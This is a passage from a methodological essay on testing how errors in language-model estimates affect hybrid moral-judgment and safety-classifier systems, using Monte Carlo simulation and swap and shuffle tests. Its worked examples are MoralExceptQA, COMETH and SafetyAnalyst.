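The price of Hank's windows remains uncertain even after correction, and a single predicted probability doesn't show this. A simulation can show how much the uncertainty matters. The researcher describes each input with a distribution instead of a single number, draws one value from each, applies the combination rule, and repeats this thousands of times. JCGM recommends this *Monte Carlo* method because it applies more widely than formulas that assume small errors, and also recommends it as a way to check those formulas.

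Suppose the stranger offers $4,000 and the median estimate of the repair cost is $3,000, with a log standard deviation of 0.7. With the same β and γ as before, predicted acceptance at the median cost is 73%. In the simulation, the middle 80% of results run from 3% to 94%, and in about a third of runs most people reject the act. The small-error formula puts the upper end of that range at 126%.

When a rule has several inputs, the researcher has to preserve the correlations between them. JCGM's method requires a joint distribution for correlated inputs, which specifies how they vary together. She can easily approximate this distribution by asking the language model many times, in varied wordings, for a complete set of inputs. She then applies the rule to each set intact. If she mixed probabilities, severities and head counts from different sets, she would be treating their errors as independent,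 which would usually make the final range too narrow.

The simulation includes only the errors that the researcher puts into it. It can't add a stakeholder the language model never listed or detect a bias that every run shares. Suppose repeated estimates of the repair cost have a log standard deviation of 0.2, but comparing the estimates with builders' quotes on similar jobs gives an error of 0.7 on the same scale. A simulation based on the repeated estimates would give a range of 53% to 84% for predicted acceptance, and most people would reject the act in 7% or 8% of runs. Using the error measured against quotes would raise that share to 34%.

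## Experiments that replace or scramble the estimates

A researcher can use algebra to work out how far a known error would move a verdict, but to find out how much a language model's actual errors matter, she has to change the inputs and see how the verdicts change. In a *swap test*, she keeps the combination rule and replaces the model's input estimates with people's. In a *scramble test*, she shuffles one input among the cases, so that the mailbox might get the repair cost for the windows, and measures how much worse the verdicts become. Only one published example of each test appears to exist for hybrid models of moral judgment, and both used language models that are now old.

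### People's inputs and GPT-4's in the same rules

Kwon and colleagues applied their theory-driven rules for MoralExceptQA to people's ratings of each feature and, separately, to GPT-4's ratings. They also tried other ways of getting a verdict from GPT-4.

They scored the verdicts in three ways. Accuracy is the percentage of cases in which the predicted yes or no matches the majority of people surveyed. Average error is the mean gap between the predicted and the actual share of people who accept the act. The remaining measure, F1, combines *precision*, the share of a system's "acceptable" verdicts that are right, with *recall*, the share of acceptable cases that it finds:

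F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

For MoralExceptQA, researchers calculate F1 for "acceptable" and for "unacceptable" and average the two, weighted by the number of cases. The table gives F1 out of 100.

| Method | F1 | Accuracy | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 gives a verdict directly | 83.18 | 84.29% | 0.29 |
| GPT-4 answers guiding questions, then gives a verdict | 67.01 | 72.13% | 0.37 |
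| GPT-4 chooses the features and rates them; a regression combines them | 83.58 | 83.33% | 0.10 |
| GPT-4 rates features taken from theory; a regression combines them | 84.34 | 84.13% | 0.10 |
| GPT-4 rates features taken from theory; theory-driven rules combine them | 84.34 | 84.13% | 0.11 |
| People rate features taken from theory; theory-driven rules combine them | 88.27 | 88.1% | 0.08 |

The last two rows show the swap test. People's inputs gave better predictions on all three measures, but the difference amounts to very few cases. MoralExceptQA has 148 cases, yet none of the hybrid accuracies corresponds to a whole number of cases out of 148. They match 105, 106 and 111 out of 126, and 126 is the only number up to 148 that fits all three percentages. Kwon and colleagues don't explain the missing 22 cases in their main text. If they scored 126 cases, people's inputs gave the right verdict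 in five more cases than GPT-4's did.

The five-case advantage of people's inputs over GPT-4's could be luck. The evidence for people's inputs is strongest if they succeeded in every case where GPT-4's did, plus five more. Even then, if the two sets of inputs were equally good, all five of those cases would favor the same set with probability 2 · (1/2)⁵, or about 6%. The evidence is weaker if GPT-4's inputs also succeeded in some cases where people's failed.

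The average errors of 0.08 and 0.11 are more informative, because they use the whole percentage instead of just the majority. Part of each error comes from the survey. In Hank's story, 60 people judged each case, so the percentage who accepted an act is typically 3 to 5 points away from the figure for the whole population. Even a perfect model of the population would have an average error of 0.03 to 0.05 on such cases. The error with people's inputs was fairly close to that limit, and the error with GPT-4's inputs was about three points higher.

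Some of those three points may be random error. If Kwon and colleagues averaged the ratings of many people, as is usual, the human inputs contain less random error than a single answer from GPT-4. They could have tested this by averaging GPT-4's answers over several wordings, or by giving the rules one person's ratings at a time.

The gap also depends on whether they refitted the rules to each set of inputs, because refitting would hide differences in level or spread between the sets. Their main text doesn't specify whether they did this for the theory-driven formulas.

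### Fitting and testing on the same cases

Kwon and colleagues trained their regressions to predict human judgments, but their main text describes no test on held-out cases, meaning cases left out of the fitting. Without one, a regression can look good by chance. When k useless features go into a linear regression on n cases, they are expected to explain a share of the variance equal to

k / (n − 1)

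For the 28 cannonball cases, Kwon and colleagues list four main features, such as whether the art will be ruined and how badly the child needs to jump. Four meaningless ratings would explain about 15% (4/27) of the variance by chance. Ten would explain 37%, so chance fit could be a worse problem when GPT-4 proposes a long list of features itself.

This matters less for the swap test than for the other comparisons in the table. People's inputs and GPT-4's have the same features, so fitting makes both look better by about the same amount. GPT-4's direct verdicts were not fitted to these cases, which puts them at a disadvantage. That probably explains much of the difference between their average error of 0.29 and the hybrid models' 0.10 or 0.11. A regression fitted to survey percentages learns to predict values like 30% or 60%, while a model asked for a verdict may put nearly all its probability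 on one answer.

The hybrid models did no better than GPT-4 alone on yes-or-no verdicts. In a 2023 workshop version of their study, Kwon and colleagues reported a gain of 20 points in F1 over the previous best system, which used the older InstructGPT. GPT-4 could achieve nearly 19 of those points by giving verdicts directly, without writing down any feature ratings, so the high F1 score is weak evidence that the ratings are good.

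Jin and colleagues designed their guiding questions to make a model consider a rule's purpose and who gains or loses before it gives a verdict. The questions raised InstructGPT's F1 from 53.94 to 64.47 but lowered GPT-4's from 83.18 to 67.01. When GPT-4 answered similar questions and a separate rule combined the answers, F1 was about 84. The questions weren't identical, so this isn't a clean test of the combining rule, but it suggests that GPT-4 was worse at combining its intermediate answers than at producing them.

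### How much the inputs could matter

A swap test needs an upper limit, which comes from running the rule on people's estimates, and a lower limit, which would come from running it on shuffled, and therefore useless, estimates. Kwon and colleagues report no shuffled version, but the composition of the test set gives a rough idea of the lower limit.

If its inputs were useless, a regression would predict nearly the same percentage for every case under the same rule. In Jin and colleagues' data, most people reject the act in 43 of the 54 property cases, half of the 66 queue cases and half of the 28 cannonball cases. Giving one verdict per rule would get 43 + 33 + 14 = 90 of the 148 cases right, or 61%. Accuracy with GPT-4's inputs was 84%, most of the way from 61% to the 88% reached with people's inputs. The comparison is approximate because the hybrid scores seem to leave out 22 cases.

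The room for improvement differs greatly between rules. For property, useless inputs already give 80% accuracy, so even perfect repair estimates could add at most 20 percentage points. Some verdicts would be the same under any reasonable estimate. Suppose nine kinds of damage cost between $50 and $5,000 to repair, and the stranger offers $100, $1,000, $10,000, $100,000 or $1 million for each. Under Hank's rule with β = 1, every act is acceptable at the three highest offers, whichever of the nine repair costs it is given. Shuffling the costs therefore can't change those 27 verdicts, so at least 60% of the 45 verdicts would stay the same even though the costs no longer matched the damage.

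The average error of the repair estimates would be more informative, but only for offers close to the repair cost. A better test would use many cases in which the offer is between half and twice the repair cost, because a wrong estimate changes the prediction in that range.

### The fishing story

The same swap on the fishing story shows more clearly how a yes-or-no score can hide a difference between inputs.

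| Method | Average error | Accuracy | Correlation with people's judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's inputs and the theory-driven rule | 0.06 | 100% | 0.96 |
| GPT-4's inputs and the theory-driven rule | 0.13 | 100% | 0.92 |
| GPT-4 gives a verdict directly | 0.44 | 50% | 0.66 |

GPT-4's inputs doubled the average error but changed no verdicts. If 76% of people accept an act, a prediction of 63% counts as correct because both are above 50%. A researcher who reported only accuracy would conclude that the inputs were interchangeable, and the correlations would also suggest that they nearly were.

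In this story, unlike in MoralExceptQA, the hybrid model was much more accurate than GPT-4's direct verdicts. Kwon and colleagues describe those verdicts as completely unresponsive to the morally relevant features. A correlation of 0.66 suggests some response, though not enough to move the predictions to the correct side of 0.5. The rule came from an earlier study of the same kind of story, so its form already contained much of the information the hybrid model needed. The result is good evidence that GPT-4 could supply usable inputs to a suitable rule, but it doesn't show that the method would work for a new moral problem whose rule nobody has worked out.

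Kwon and colleagues replaced both of the rule's inputs together. Replacing the utilities and the head counts of interested people one at a time would show whether GPT-4's "too accurate" utilities caused the larger error. If people's utilities with GPT-4's head counts gave an error of 0.06, and GPT-4's utilities with people's head counts gave 0.13, the utilities would be the cause. The two effects may not add up to the total, because a wrong utility matters only when the rule uses it, which depends on the head count.

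### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the swap test with a model from 2025 or 2026. A current model might rate the features better than GPT-4 did, or give ratings that are more accurate and less like people's.

The closest later work compares hybrid models with language models that judge alone. In tests of COMETH, Morlat and colleagues asked language models directly whether people would blame, support or feel neutral about each act. The models' average rates of agreement with people's judgments were mostly 44% to 46%, compared with about 60% for COMETH. Llama 8B often failed to give one of the three permitted answers, so its score partly reflects trouble with the format. COMETH had also learned from human judgments of these acts. The comparison supports the structured approach, but it doesn't show whether the language model extracted good features, because no version used features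 written by people.

*Discerning What Matters* (2025) tested an earlier step, in which a model decides what matters in a scenario. People compared answers about new moral scenarios written by language models, ordinary people and philosophers. Llama 3.3, GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1 did not differ significantly from ordinary people at identifying the morally important features, but several other models did worse at identifying or weighing them. Gemini 1.5 Flash was better than people at spotting what further information would be relevant, but did worse elsewhere. A hybrid model that lets a language model choose its own features, as one of Kwon and colleagues' did, could therefore lose accuracy before any estimates are made. The study didn't pass the features to a combination rule, so it didn't measure how much a poor choice would reduce accuracy.

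### Shuffling SafetyAnalyst's labels

Li and colleagues tested which parts of SafetyAnalyst's analysis affect its verdicts. To test extent, for example, they randomly shuffled the extent labels across all requests and recalculated the scores with the same weights. The numbers of "minor" and "major" labels stayed the same, but the labels were no longer related to the effects they were attached to.

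They did this for the two test sets that contain both harmful and harmless requests, WildGuardTest and WildJailbreak. A set of only harmful requests would have been misleading, because shuffling could improve the system's score by making it call everything unsafe. The table shows F1 for detecting harmful requests. WildGuardTest's disguised requests use tricks meant to get past safety systems.

| What the researchers shuffled | WildGuardTest, plain | WildGuardTest, disguised | WildJailbreak, plain |
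|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.9 | 79.6 | 88.8 |
| Likelihood labels | 82.0 | 74.4 | 76.6 |
| Extent labels | 90.7 | 80.0 | 89.1 |
| Immediacy labels | 90.5 | 80.5 | 89.3 |
| Types of harmful action | 88.6 | 78.8 | 87.4 |
| Everything about harms | 78.6 | 71.1 | 76.6 |
| Everything about benefits | 89.9 | 79.6 | 88.5 |

Likelihood labels mattered far more than any other label, and extent and immediacy labels made almost no difference. On WildJailbreak, shuffling the extent labels changed F1 by only about 0.3, about the effect of correcting one false alarm in the 300-request test set.

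Shuffling the likelihood labels lowered SafetyAnalyst's F1 on WildJailbreak from 88.8 to 76.6. That drop of 12.2 points is more than half of its 22.1-point advantage over a system that calls every request unsafe. Half of the test requests are harmful, so such a system has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 66.7.

### Why likelihood matters and extent doesn't

The fitted weights largely explain these results. Low-likelihood harms have almost no weight, so whether a harm counts at all depends on its likelihood label. All extents above "minor" count equally. Benefits also have little influence, because the fitted importance of a benefit is 7.59% that of a harm.

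An invented example shows how shuffling likelihoods produces mistakes. Suppose each harm labelled "high" likelihood adds 0.1 to the score, harms labelled "low" add nothing and benefits subtract 1 in total. A harmless request has 90 possible harms, all labelled "low". A harmful one has 210, of which 60 are labelled "high". Across both requests, 60 of the 300 labels are "high", so after shuffling each harm has a 20% chance of being labelled "high".

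| Request | "High" labels | Score | "High" labels after shuffling | Score after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0 of 90 | −1.0 | 18 of 90 | 0.8 |
| Harmful | 60 of 210 | 5.0 | 42 of 210 | 3.2 |

The harmful request still scores as unsafe, but the harmless one now scores above zero and becomes a false alarm. Li and colleagues don't report how much of the lost F1 comes from false alarms and how much from missed harms, but their weights make false alarms more likely than missed harms.

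The harmful request still scores higher after shuffling because its list of harmful effects is longer. For the small model that Li and colleagues trained, multiplying the average counts of stakeholders, actions and effects gives about 211 harmful effects for a harmful request and 89 for a harmless one. List length alone therefore helps separate the two kinds of request, which may be why F1 stayed above 66.7 when the likelihood labels were meaningless.

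Extent is less straightforward, because shuffling also moves the "minor" labels, which give a harm a weight near zero. Suppose 30% of all the harms in the example are minor, and all of those are unlikely. Shuffling the extent labels would label about 30% of the likely harms "minor", reducing the harmful request's score from 5.0 to 3.2. The harmless request would stay at −1 because it has no likely harms, and both verdicts would still be right. SafetyAnalyst's results suggest that its real lists are similar, and that few harmless requests have a likely harm that only the label "minor" cancels out.

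### An input can be used and still be wrong

Li and colleagues' results show that a system can score well even when one of its inputs is useless. SafetyAnalyst has an F1 of 88.8, but it scores just as well when its extent labels are random, so the score is no evidence about whether the language model can judge severity. Workers approved the two kinds of label at similar rates, even though one mattered much more to the score.

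The result for likelihood is evidence that the labels contain information about which requests people consider unsafe, but it doesn't show that the labels are accurate probabilities. Suppose a language model calls every harm in an alarming request highly likely, although only 2% of such harms would happen. People usually mark alarming requests as unsafe, so the labels would still predict their verdicts, and shuffling the labels would still lower F1. But someone who read SafetyAnalyst's explanation of a verdict and took "high" to mean a chance above 70% would greatly overestimate how likely the harm was.

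Scrambling everything also doesn't show how accurate an input needs to be. In the invented example, the harmless request is still judged safe if it gets fewer than ten "high" labels. Shuffling all the labels gives it 18 on average, but shuffling half of them gives it nine. About half of the harms could therefore have random labels before this verdict changed. A researcher could measure this limit for a real system by shuffling 10% of the labels, then 20%, then 30%.

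An unused input may also contain useful information. If likely harms were usually severe as well, the fitting procedure could put all the weight on likelihood and ignore extent. Shuffling extent would then change nothing, but a rule fitted without the likelihood labels might get good results from extent alone. To measure how well a rule could perform without those labels, a researcher would have to remove them and refit the weights, because shuffling an input with the weights fixed measures only how much the existing rule relies on it.

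The mix of cases also matters. Li and colleagues warn that their result may not hold for other data, especially where people disagree about the verdict. WildJailbreak mostly contrasts clearly harmful requests with clearly harmless ones, so likelihood alone can separate them. If a dataset contrasted likely embarrassment with unlikely deaths, a rule would need to distinguish degrees of severity, which SafetyAnalyst's current weights could not do however good its labels were.

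These limits also affect what a swap test can prove. If a panel of doctors replaced every extent label in SafetyAnalyst with a correct one, the verdicts would hardly change, even if the original labels were wrong, because the rule barely uses extent labels. Researchers should therefore scramble an input first to check that it affects the verdict, and swap it only if it does. Li and colleagues report no version of SafetyAnalyst with labels chosen by people, so the likelihood labels, the obvious ones to swap, have not been tested this way.

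### Lists of different lengths

SafetyAnalyst also takes the number of effects on the list as an input, which nobody scrambled. The table gives rough list lengths, calculated from Li and colleagues' average counts. It also gives each model's F1 on the 300 WildJailbreak test requests after they fitted the weights to that model's own lists.

| Model | Harmful effects, harmful request | Harmful effects, harmless request | F1 |
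|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 413 | 148 | 91.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 127 | 46 | 87.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 242 | 113 | 88.1 |
| The small trained model | 211 | 89 | 88.8 |

GPT-4o lists more than three times as many harms as Gemini, and even lists more for a harmless request than Gemini does for a harmful one. Yet their F1 scores differ by only about four points, or roughly a dozen of the 300 requests, because the weights are fitted separately to each model's lists and so adjust for a model that consistently lists more harms.

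Li and colleagues don't report the results of applying one model's weights to another model's lists. Longer lists alone would not change any verdict. If a model listed three times as many harms and three times as many benefits with the same labels, its score would triple but keep the same sign. The verdict can change when harms and benefits grow by different factors, as they do for these models. On harmless requests, GPT-4o lists 3.2 times as many harms as Gemini but only 2.2 times as many benefits.

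Suppose the weights for Gemini's lists average 0.010 per harm and 0.008 per benefit in a borderline harmless request, and the weights for GPT-4o's lists average 0.010 per harm and 0.012 per benefit in a borderline harmful request. These averages are invented, but the numbers of effects come from Li and colleagues' counts.

| Request and weights | Score with Gemini's list | Score with GPT-4o's list |
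|---|---|---|
| Harmless request, Gemini's weights | 46 × 0.010 − 74 × 0.008 = −0.13 | 148 × 0.010 − 167 × 0.008 = 0.14 |
| Harmful request, GPT-4o's weights | 127 × 0.010 − 124 × 0.012 = −0.22 | 413 × 0.010 − 332 × 0.012 = 0.15 |

Each model classifies its request correctly with its own weights. Swapping the weights makes the system flag GPT-4o's list for a harmless request as harmful and miss the harm in Gemini's list for a harmful request. Real transfers could go better or worse, because the models also use the labels differently. Most requests score further from zero than these two and would keep their verdicts.

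List length matters much more if an operator uses a cut-off other than zero. With the small model's lists, a quarter of the WildJailbreak requests score above 3.71, so an operator might send every request above that score to a human reviewer. If a new model made all the lists twice as long with the same mix of labels, any request that used to score above 1.86 would go to the reviewer.

A direct test would fit a set of weights to each model's lists, then try every set on every model's lists for the same requests. If F1 fell only when the weights and lists came from different models, the weights would have been fitted to one model's tendencies, and a designer would need to refit them for each new language model. Li and colleagues published the 18.5 million labels and other features that their larger models generated, so other researchers could do much of this work without generating new ones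 where two models covered the same requests.
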